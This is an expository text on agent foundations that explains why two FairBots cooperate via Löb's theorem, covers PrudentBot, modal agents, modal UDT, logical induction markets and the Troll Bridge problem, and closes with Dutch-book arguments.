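
### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Slepnev first showed. This result is less obvious, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other's, and one might expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B mean "the second cooperates with the first". As before, □ means "Peano arithmetic proves".

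1. By the definition of FairBot, □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed. The argument depends only on the definition in step 1, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can also search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems have enough in common.

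The result depends on FairBot's default. If two programs instead cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, both defect. The proof uses the same five steps, with A and B standing for the programs' defections.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a post from 2026, gives a more intuitive argument. A player betrays her opponent if she defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates if and only if there is a proof that her opponent does not betray her. Suppose Ann and Bob are both fair. If there is a proof that Ann cooperates, there is also a proof that she does not betray Bob, so Bob cooperates. Bob therefore never betrays Ann. This reasoning proves that Bob does not betray Ann, so Ann cooperates, and Bob cooperates for the same reason.

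This kind of fairness can be written formally as a condition James Payor proposed: an agent cooperates if and only if it is provable that, if the agent's own cooperation is provable, the opponent cooperates. *Is there only one FairBot?* reports that this condition is equivalent to FairBot's original definition.

### PrudentBot and its stronger proof system

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, so it gets a payoff of 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, even though cooperating with a trusting opponent may seem virtuous. Their example is a woman with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus, which plays the part of CooperateBot,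 yet nobody would infect their friends in return for a virus not mutating.

PrudentBot is designed to exploit CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. It cooperates only if both of these checks succeed:

- Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

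PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because the check uses PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would cooperate too. So a proof that FairBot defects has to rely on the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot. It would also defect against copies of itself, since its own defection against DefectBot likewise depends on the absence of a proof.

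The need for a consistency assumption is easy to overlook. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, the author proposed a neater PrudentBot that doesn't refer to DefectBot. The author later realised that even proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires a consistency assumption, and concluded that this was probably fatal to the proposal.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, which means that a formula of provability logic determines what they do. Let X(Z) mean "X cooperates with Z", and let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. With FB, PB and DB for FairBot, PrudentBot and DefectBot, the formulas are

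$$FB(Z) \leftrightarrow \Box Z(FB),$$

$$PB(Z) \leftrightarrow \Box Z(PB) \wedge \Box(\neg\Box\bot \rightarrow \neg Z(DB)).$$

The second half of PrudentBot's formula expresses provability in PA+1, because a proof in PA+1 amounts to a proof in PA that assumes ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. A modal agent's formula may refer to how the opponent treats the agent itself and each of a fixed list of simpler modal agents, but every such reference must be inside a box.

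When two modal agents meet, each one's formula refers to the other's choice, so their choices have to solve a pair of simultaneous equations. Logicians call a solution a fixed point. Such equations can have no solution, as with "p if and only if not p", or two, as with "p if and only if p". But if every reference is inside a box, there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. *A primer on provability logic* adds that a program can calculate it.

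A modal agent therefore responds only to how its opponent behaves, not to how the opponent's code is written. CliqueBot is not a modal agent because it treats copies of itself differently when their code is written differently.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs its check on a third party. Suppose a modal agent's formula depends only on how the opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA can then prove that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent's formula therefore gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

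### A match worked out level by level

A Kripke model gives a mechanical way to find out what two modal agents do. Sentences in the model are true or false at different possible worlds, which here form a chain of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement □P is true at a level if P is true at every lower level. No level is below 0, so every statement that begins with □ is true there, even □⊥. At higher levels □⊥ is false. As the level increases, the agents' choices eventually stop changing, and those final choices are the ones they actually make.

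To work out how PrudentBot plays against FairBot, we first need to know how FairBot plays against DefectBot, because PrudentBot's second check refers to that match. DefectBot defects at every level. At level 0 FairBot cooperates with it, because everything counts as provable there. From level 1 upwards FairBot defects, because DefectBot defects at level 0.

Now take PrudentBot and FairBot together:

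- **Level 0.** All boxed statements are true, so both agents cooperate.
- **Level 1.** FairBot cooperates because PrudentBot cooperated at level 0. PrudentBot's first check succeeds because FairBot cooperated at level 0. The second check disregards level 0, where PA counts as inconsistent, so it succeeds too. Both cooperate.
- **Level 2.** PrudentBot's second check now covers level 1, where FairBot defects against DefectBot as required. Everything else is as before, and both cooperate.

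Nothing changes at higher levels, so the two agents cooperate. The table also includes a weakened PrudentBot that uses PA for both checks. C stands for cooperation and D for defection:

| Agent and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |
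| Weakened PrudentBot against FairBot | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against weakened PrudentBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The weakened PrudentBot's second check includes level 0, where FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the check fails from level 1 upwards. FairBot therefore defects from level 2 upwards.

Two of the paper's authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that does such calculations and used it to check the paper's results. Deciding whether a formula of provability logic is provable can take a very long time in the worst case, but the formulas for these agents are short. In 2015, MIRI researchers extended the program to cover a decision theory playing a version of Newcomb's problem. Its answer contradicted one they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked their proof, they found an error.

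### From unlimited proofs to real programs

Barasz and colleagues introduce their agents as algorithms but prove their theorems about formulas of arithmetic. Their FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *any* length, so it needs an oracle, as Slepnev's agent does. They acknowledge this as a "bait-and-switch" and justify it by saying that logicians have versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that with the right parameters all their results hold for real algorithms.

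Critch supplied such a version of Löb's theorem and applied it to FairBot. Let FairBot_k be a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters, and let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters. For a statement p(k) about the number k, the theorem is that

$$\text{if } \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k)\big), \text{ then } \vdash \forall k > \hat{k},\; p(k)$$

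for some threshold k̂, where ⊢ means that the formal system proves what follows. The function f sets the limit on proof length, and it must grow fast enough to leave room for the argument. A proof about k has to mention k, which takes about log k digits, and the system also has to prove that the proof exists. If checking proofs is efficient, it is enough for f to grow faster than log k.

Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The limit on proof length is k, which grows much faster than log k, so the theorem applies. Two copies of FairBot_k therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extends the result to different programs with different limits, provided that each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and searches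 through longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

FairBot thus passes the program test without an oracle, but the theorem does not specify how large k must be, and the number of texts to search grows exponentially with k. PrudentBot is harder to adapt. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, remarks that the details of the proof search matter more for PrudentBot and still raise open problems. The assurance that *all* the theorems carry over therefore went beyond what anyone had shown in detail.

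### Which robust programs cooperate with each other

An agent that cooperates with rewritten copies of itself may still fail to cooperate with an agent built on a different principle. Oesterheld tested this for four programs, including FairBot, PrudentBot and a program by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

The remaining program, Oesterheld's own, returns to running the opponent. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a probability ε of ending the chain, so with ε at 10 per cent the chain lasts ten steps on average. A large ε would make the program too easy to exploit. In Oesterheld's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting against a cooperator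 gives the defector 4. DefectBot would then get 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if ε is above two thirds.

All four programs cooperate with each other once PrudentBot is adjusted. For example, suppose PA proves that Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot. Then FairBot cooperates, and Oesterheld's program, which copies FairBot, cooperates too. Since provable cooperation therefore implies actual cooperation, it follows by Löb's theorem that both programs cooperate. PrudentBot needs adjusting because it requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and Oesterheld's program does so only with probability 1 − ε. PrudentBot therefore has to accept defection with some lower probability, such as 0.9 if ε is 0.1. CliqueBot defects against all four programs, and they defect against it.

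Programmers in an actual competition used cruder methods. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many programs searched for text that amounted to a promise to cooperate. Filan doubts that this strategy makes sense on reflection, but thinks such tricks can be better than nothing for a program that can do little computation.

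Language models offer another way to read an opponent's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the opponent's program, write one in response, and revise it using the scores it earns. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first using language models to interpret opponents' code. The method solved several simple coordination games and a cooperative foraging task on a grid. A language model can recognise two differently written programs as equivalent, which CliqueBot cannot, but its reading is only approximate, so it cannot replace the proof that makes FairBot unexploitable.

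### Modal UDT and its possible acts

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, applied the same logic to his own decision theory. In the simplest case there is one act, A, which the agent either performs or does not, and one good outcome, O:

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box(A \rightarrow O).$$

The agent acts (A) if and only if it is provable that acting leads to the good outcome (O), which is written A ↔ □(A → O). If O happens exactly when the agent acts, then A → O is trivially provable, and the agent acts. If O happens exactly when the agent does not act, the formula reduces to A ↔ □¬A. At level 0 the agent acts, since everything is provable there. At every higher level it does not act, because ¬A is false at level 0. So the agent does not act, and O happens.

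With more acts and outcomes, this becomes modal UDT. One version is Soares and Fallenstein's best-first search, written as a set of formulas.

In the comments on cousin_it's post, Fallenstein uses the same framework to define a decision theory and a decision problem. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each act, in which every reference to acts and outcomes is inside a box. A decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, which may refer to the agent's acts directly. The definitions differ because the world can run the agent, whereas the agent can only prove things about the world. Both are as exact as Joyce's definition of a supposition function, though they contain no probabilities.

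The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* observes that provability in a fixed theory of arithmetic has a "unique and non-problematic meaning", unlike necessity or knowledge. In modal UDT, an act is possible if Peano arithmetic (PA) does not prove that the agent won't take it. This definition therefore avoids the vagueness of a similarity relation between worlds.

But this notion of possibility is unlike the ordinary one, because whether an agent could have taken an act can depend on the order in which it checks its options. In the choice between $5 and $10, suppose the agent checks the $5 act first. At level 0 it takes the $5, because "taking $5 yields $10" counts as provable there. At every higher level it takes the $10. Taking $5 is thus possible, but only at a level where PA is inconsistent. If the agent checks the $10 act first, it takes the $10 at every level, and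 PA proves that it does. Taking $5 is then impossible, and PA proves that it would yield $10, or any other amount. Fallenstein points out that such spurious proofs are harmless when the agent is getting the best outcome anyway.

A decision problem is fair if the outcome provably depends only on which act the agent takes. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that on any fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival modal decision theory, provided that its proof system can prove what the rival chooses and what the rival gets. A comment adds that it is always enough to add an axiom asserting the consistency of a sufficiently high system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2, and so on. But for every version of modal UDT, one can construct a fair problem on which it fails.

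The guarantee also fails when the world responds to a prediction of the agent's act. Suppose one problem rewards the agent if PA proves that it presses a button, and another rewards it if PA proves that it does not. No modal decision theory wins both. At level 0, every boxed statement is true in both problems, so the theory must make the same choice in each. PA proves only what is true at all levels, so it cannot prove both that the agent presses the button in the first problem and that it does not in the second. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* notes that an agent can win both problems if the predictor uses the much stronger system PA+100. The difficulty seems to return when there are enough different acts and each has a problem that rewards it.

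### How a philosopher would judge these agents

FairBot's success need not be a counterexample to causal decision theory (CDT). Critch imagines two FairBots in separate rooms that print their choices at the same moment. What one prints has no effect on the other, so CDT seems to favour printing "defect". Critch replies that no program can defect while a FairBot cooperates with it, so that outcome is unavailable. But a player choosing which program to submit does affect what her opponent's program does, because it reads her code. If that program is a FairBot, CDT recommends submitting one that will provably cooperate.

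FairBot's formula does not mention payoffs, so FairBot would cooperate with CooperateBot even if it gained nothing by doing so. A philosopher would therefore call it a strategy rather than a theory of rational choice. Modal UDT is closer to such a theory because it takes a ranking of outcomes as an input, but nobody has derived its rule from axioms about preference. The case for PrudentBot over FairBot rests on an intuition about a cold virus rather than a general principle.

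It is difficult to define optimality in a way that would justify PrudentBot. For any agent, some opponent cooperates with everyone except that agent, so no agent can do at least as well as every other agent against all opponents. Barasz and colleagues find that restricting the opponents to modal agents does not remove the difficulty, because whenever two modal agents behave differently, some modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot loses TrollBot's cooperation because it defects against DefectBot, which would otherwise exploit it.

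Counting only modal opponents can also hide a weakness. JustBot cooperates with any agent that provably cooperates with FairBot, so a program that recognises FairBot's code and cooperates only with FairBot will exploit JustBot. Modal agents can't do this because JustBot and FairBot behave identically, so a criterion that counted only modal opponents would rate the two equally.

Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with some version of FairBot. The agent settles on defecting against DefectBot by some finite level. Suppose a version of FairBot behaves like DefectBot up to a higher level K and looks for proofs of cooperation only above K. The agent will defect against this FairBot too. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one would realistically meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot to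 arise naturally. They have no formal version of this argument, and they list the search for a satisfactory criterion of optimality as an open problem.

Their list also includes games with several good equilibria, games with more than two players, and the use of probabilities in place of proofs. Oesterheld's program involves chance, but we can reason about it in PA by treating the random bits as part of the program's input, and the agent still has no credences. If FairBot's opponent is 99 per cent likely to cooperate but there is no proof that it will, FairBot defects, just as it does against DefectBot.

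## Probabilities for agents uncertain about mathematics

An agent with credences could treat an opponent that is 99 per cent likely to cooperate differently from one that never cooperates. But if the opponent is a program, what it will do is a mathematical question, and standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics.

### Logical omniscience

If A implies B, the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability that B is true and A is false, so B is at least as probable as A. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. An agent whose probabilities obey the usual laws must therefore be at least as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must be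 just as sure that it is false. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

The requirement causes particular trouble when an agent reasons about her own program. If she knows the program's text and it will output 1, then "A() = 1" is a theorem, just like a fact about π. She must give it probability 1 before she has finished deliberating, so EDT cannot evaluate her other acts. She also cannot be unsure what a predictor will forecast by running a copy of her program. FDT also requires her to suppose that the program gives an output it does not give, and Schwarz objects that no coherent probability function can represent this supposition.

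The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. In 1967 Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort that thinking takes. In the same year Ian Hacking proposed weakening the rules so that a person's probabilities have to respect an implication only once she knows about it.

Daniel Garber (1983) started from a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. This counted strongly in Einstein's favour, although nobody had learned anything new about Mercury, only that the theory implied what they had already observed. Garber treated "the theory implies the observation" as a basic sentence that a scientist can be unsure about, and required her to be omniscient only about how "and", "or" and "not" combine such sentences.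 Haim Gaifman (2004) assigned probabilities within a limited set of sentences and required them to be coherent only within that set.

These philosophers worked out which demands to drop. They gave less guidance on what probability a person should assign to an implication she suspects but has not proved.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI proposed an algorithm that revises its probabilities every day. Each sentence φ in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic (PA), has a price between $0 and $1. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm's probability for φ on day n is that day's price, written Pₙ(φ). Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly publishes results, so that by day n it has published, say, every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

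A trader is a program that each day produces a strategy for buying and selling shares at the current prices. The number of shares it trades must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot make it switch from buying a whole share to selling one. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to write out its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

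Suppose that φ and its negation, ¬φ, both cost $0.60. A trader can sell one share in each without having any idea what φ means:

| | If φ is true | If φ is false |
|---|---|---|
| Received for the two shares | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Owed on the share in φ | $1.00 | $0 |
| Owed on the share in ¬φ | $0 | $1.00 |
| Profit | $0.20 | $0.20 |

If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this every day, and its profit will grow without limit.

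For the exact definition of exploitation, Garrabrant and colleagues need a way to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They consider every plausible world, which is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published so far true. Let Tᵢ be the trader's transaction on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value in world W of everything it holds after n days. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

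$$\{\,W(T_1 + \dots + T_n) : n \geq 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\,\}$$

is bounded below but not bounded above. That is, there is a fixed sum that it never plausibly loses more than, but no limit on what it may plausibly have gained. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

A trader can exploit the market without ever owning a share that pays out. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader that buys ten shares in φ at $0.20 and ten in ψ at $0.30 spends $5. Once the proof appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

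The definition allows temporary mistakes. If φ and ¬φ each cost $0.60 for a million days and $0.50 after that, the trader in the table makes $200,000 and then stops gaining, so it has not exploited the market.

### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

The algorithm has to choose prices that depend on what the traders will do, which in turn depends on the prices. If traders could react abruptly to a change in price, there might be no suitable prices. Suppose a sentence χ is true if and only if its own price today is below $0.50. A trader that bought χ below $0.50 and sold it at $0.50 or above would make money at any price. Requiring trades to vary continuously with prices prevents this, because a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

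With a single trader, a price-adjustment rule can add to each sentence's price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtract the number it would sell, stopping at $0 or $1. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. Any purchase below $1 or sale above $0 would move the price, so at those unchanged prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit.

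For example, suppose a trader calculates how far the prices of φ and ¬φ together exceed $1 and sells that many shares in each. If the sum is below $1, it buys shares equal to the shortfall instead. At $0.60 each, the excess is 0.2, so it sells a fifth of a share in both, and the rule lowers both prices to $0.40. The trader would then buy a fifth of a share in both, which would send the prices back to $0.60. The fixed points are the pairs of prices that add up to $1, but repeating the adjustment from $0.60 would never reach one, so the algorithm instead searches through possible lists of prices until it finds one at which the trader would gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Over all days, these gains add up to no more than $1.

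To deal with every efficient trader at once, the algorithm combines them into a single supertrader:

1. It lists all efficiently computable traders by pairing every program with every possible time limit. On day n it uses only the first n traders on the list.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever the copy could plausibly lose more than its budget.
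3. It adds up all the trades, giving the copy of the k-th trader with budget b a weight of $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the copies can never lose more than $2 between them.

If any trader on the list exploited the market, one of its copies would too. That copy's gains would outgrow the $2 that the others might lose, so the supertrader would also exploit the market. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the supertrader gains at most $1 in total. Therefore, no efficient trader exploits the market.

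### What a logical inductor guarantees

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high price, making at least $0.20 each time without ever holding more than one share.

The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Theorems have a limit of 1 and refutable sentences a limit of 0. A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute has a limit strictly between the two. If the price of such a sentence sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at $0.50, another at $0.25, another at $0.125 and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but there would always be a plausible world in which all the shares paid out. PA can neither prove nor refute "PA is consistent", so a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain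 that PA is consistent.

In the limit, a logical inductor is as omniscient about theorems as a classical probability function. Its main advantage is how quickly it learns them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes far longer to run on each successive input, and PA has no general proof that its outputs stay in this range. For each input n, the sentence "the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down but may take centuries to check. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches $1, however long the proofs are. The same holds for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can list. They call this learning in a timely manner, and compare it to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

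Where traders have no pattern they can use, the prices settle on frequencies. If nobody can efficiently predict certain very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10 until the inductor has time to compute the digit. The prices also come to reflect logical relations between sentences whose truth is still unknown. If exactly one of three sentences is true in each case, their prices will approach a total of $1 long before the inductor can determine which one it is.

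A logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices become accurate too. Suppose each day's list includes a sentence that is true if and only if its own price that day is below $0.80. The prices of these sentences approach $0.80, so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of $0.80 each will fall on. A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, its current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above 95 per cent, is at least 95 per cent.

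### Limits of the guarantees

All these results concern what happens eventually, and there is no general way to compute how long that takes. Suppose a computer could calculate, for any sentence φ and any margin, a deadline after which the price of φ must stay within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem of PA. We could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, trying smaller and smaller margins in search of a day past the deadline when the price was too low. One search would succeed, because the limiting price of φ is below $1 if φ is not a theorem. But no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is a theorem of PA, so no computer can calculate these deadlines.

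The criterion also places no constraint on the probabilities an inductor assigns on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. Two inductors can therefore assign completely different probabilities to a conjecture today. The criterion gives no grounds for preferring either, so a philosopher cannot use it to determine what it is rational to believe now.

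Nobody could use the algorithm in practice. It simulates an ever-growing list of traders and finds prices by brute force, which takes far longer than the traders' own computations. It also can't be directed to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Still, it is a definite program, which is what agent-foundations researchers ask for. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski calls a logical inductor an ideal that a large but finite computer could run.

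Finally, an inductor's guarantees depend on which traders count. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly for mathematical convenience, and they note that stricter time limits would give faster but "dumber" inductors. Under any limit, traders that take longer than it allows can still beat the market. When shares in the digits of π cost $0.10, a trader with enough time to calculate the digits can buy only the winning shares and make $0.90 on each.

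### Conditioning on one's own act

The obvious way to get a decision theory from these prices is to calculate conditional probabilities. An agent using a logical inductor would rank each act a by

$$V_n(a) = \sum_u u \, \frac{P_n(A() = a \text{ and } U() = u)}{P_n(A() = a)}.$$

This is EDT applied to mathematical facts about the agent's program. Soares recalls that Wei Dai hoped for an approach of this kind. It has a clear advantage over EDT with classical probabilities. The agent can know the text of its program without already being certain what the program will output, so several acts can have positive probability while it deliberates.

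A problem arises when the agent faces similar choices day after day and never picks act b. The inductor learns that "the agent picks b on day n" is always false, so the price of that sentence approaches zero. Suppose it has reached $0.001. The conditional probability of getting $10 is then 90 per cent if "the agent picks b and gets $10" costs $0.0009, but only 10 per cent if it costs $0.0001. This difference matters a great deal to the agent, but the two prices are less than a tenth of a cent apart, and a trader who corrects the error can earn no more than that on each share. The less likely the agent is to pick b, the less reason traders have to get b's conditional value right. The agent may therefore keep avoiding b because of a mistaken belief that it never tests.

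Early prices can push the ratio above 1, which makes no sense for a probability. If "φ and ψ" costs $0.12 and ψ costs $0.01, the probability of φ given ψ comes out as 12. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1, and they also use 1 when ψ has a price of zero. When an act has a price of zero, this convention assigns probability 1 both to its paying $10 and to its paying nothing.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on any sentence consistent with PA gives another logical inductor, with all the same guarantees. But if the agent does not pick b, PA refutes the sentence "A() = b", so this result does not apply to the acts an agent rejects. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved, a mathematician could sensibly say that if it were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. Now that there is a proof, any statement can be derived from the theorem's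 negation. Garrabrant and colleagues expect an inductor to give reasonable answers to such questions while a proof is still far off, but they have not proved this.

One remedy is to make the agent try every act occasionally, so that no act's probability vanishes too fast. But as Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, if one of the acts is pressing a button that destroys the world, the agent will eventually press it. The agent also learns only what happens when it picks an act as an experiment, and a predictor may respond differently to a deliberate choice.

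### Troll Bridge

Even an agent that gives every unrefuted act a positive probability can reach a strange conclusion by conditioning. Demski describes such a case in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10.

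Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so crossing looks safe. If an agent assigned a 1 per cent probability to PA being inconsistent, and did not treat its own choice as evidence about arithmetic, it would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Suppose, however, that the agent is an evidential one that follows two rules:

- **Rule 1.** If PA proves that it will not cross, it crosses. This is Nesov's chicken rule, which was meant to exclude spurious proofs.
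- **Rule 2.** Otherwise, it crosses only if its expected utility conditional on crossing is above 0. It gives probability 1 to everything PA proves, and a positive probability to everything PA does not refute.

Let B be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. It did not cross under Rule 2. If Rule 2 had applied, the agent would have been certain of B, its expected utility conditional on crossing would have been −10, and it would have stayed put.
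3. So it crossed under Rule 1, which means that PA proves it will not cross. But PA can check that this proof exists and apply Rule 1, so it also proves that the agent will cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent is therefore certain that crossing would end in an explosion. Since PA is consistent, Rule 1 never applies, and under Rule 2 the agent does not cross, even though crossing would have been safe.

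The agent may still think that PA is almost certainly consistent. But conditional on crossing, it is certain that PA is inconsistent, whether the probability it first gave to inconsistency was 1 per cent or one in a billion. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats this as the mark of a genuine Troll Bridge problem. An agent that didn't cross because it seriously doubted PA's consistency would merely be cautious.

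The inference is correct for an outside observer because, given the agent's program, only an inconsistency in PA could make the agent cross. But it is bizarre as a guide to choice, because the agent reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing a bridge. A causal decision theorist will recognise the pattern from simple EDT's advice in the smoking case.

*Troll Bridge* also covers agents that act only on proofs. Their failure to cross is less surprising, since they cannot prove that PA is consistent. It is more worrying that they prove crossing would be disastrous, when they ought to be uncertain. One reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent's code does by default when its search for a proof fails. Demski replied that an agent's good sense should not depend on such a detail, and that one can redesign the troll to suit the agent's code. An earlier post,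 *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, contains a similar agent, which takes a certain action only if its theory is inconsistent.

A logical inductor does not become certain of a theorem as soon as a proof exists, so the argument may fail for an agent that uses one. Demski finds this way of avoiding the argument unprincipled, because making the inductor follow logic more closely would improve its beliefs by every standard it was built to meet but make its choices worse.

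An agent can also avoid the problem by evaluating acts by something other than conditional probability. If it can still expect a good result from crossing after PA has proved B, step 2 fails and Löb's theorem no longer applies. Eisenstat used Troll Bridge to argue for decision theories of this kind, which Demski calls CDT in a broad sense that includes logical as well as physical dependence. But Demski argues that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones.

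Demski proposes calculating the conditional and counterfactual expectations separately and requiring them to agree in real situations, though not in every hypothetical one. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing on both calculations. Under the hypothesis that B is provable, the conditional expectation falls to −10 but the counterfactual one stays at 10. The agent would therefore still cross under that hypothesis, so the proof of B fails and the two expectations remain equal in the real situation. Demski had not constructed an agent that works like this, and he left open which rules its counterfactual expectations should obey.

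Probabilities do remove some other difficulties that stem from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents will preserve their own properties over time. Agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard before acting run into Löb's theorem here. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents who reason with probabilities do not face the same obstacle, and the paper sketches positive results for several versions of UDT.

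### Exploitation as a test of rationality

The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the requirement that an agent avoid Dutch books, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used to argue for the laws of probability. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee her a loss. The $0.60 prices for φ and ¬φ allow one, since a bookmaker can make $0.20 from them whatever happens. An agent can avoid every Dutch book only if her prices obey the laws of probability.

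Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that this argument demands too much of anyone who is not logically omniscient, because a bookmaker can win by knowing a logical fact that the agent does not. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and the agent sells a share in that claim for $0.10, a bookmaker who has calculated the digit is certain to make $0.90.

Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookmaker's computing power, but that would not be enough by itself, because for any single mathematical question there is a very fast program with the right answer written into it. So they also ignore any profit that stays below some limit, which means that the bookmaker has to find a pattern it can keep using. As a result, their criterion, unlike a Dutch book, can never show that an agent is irrational from her current beliefs alone.

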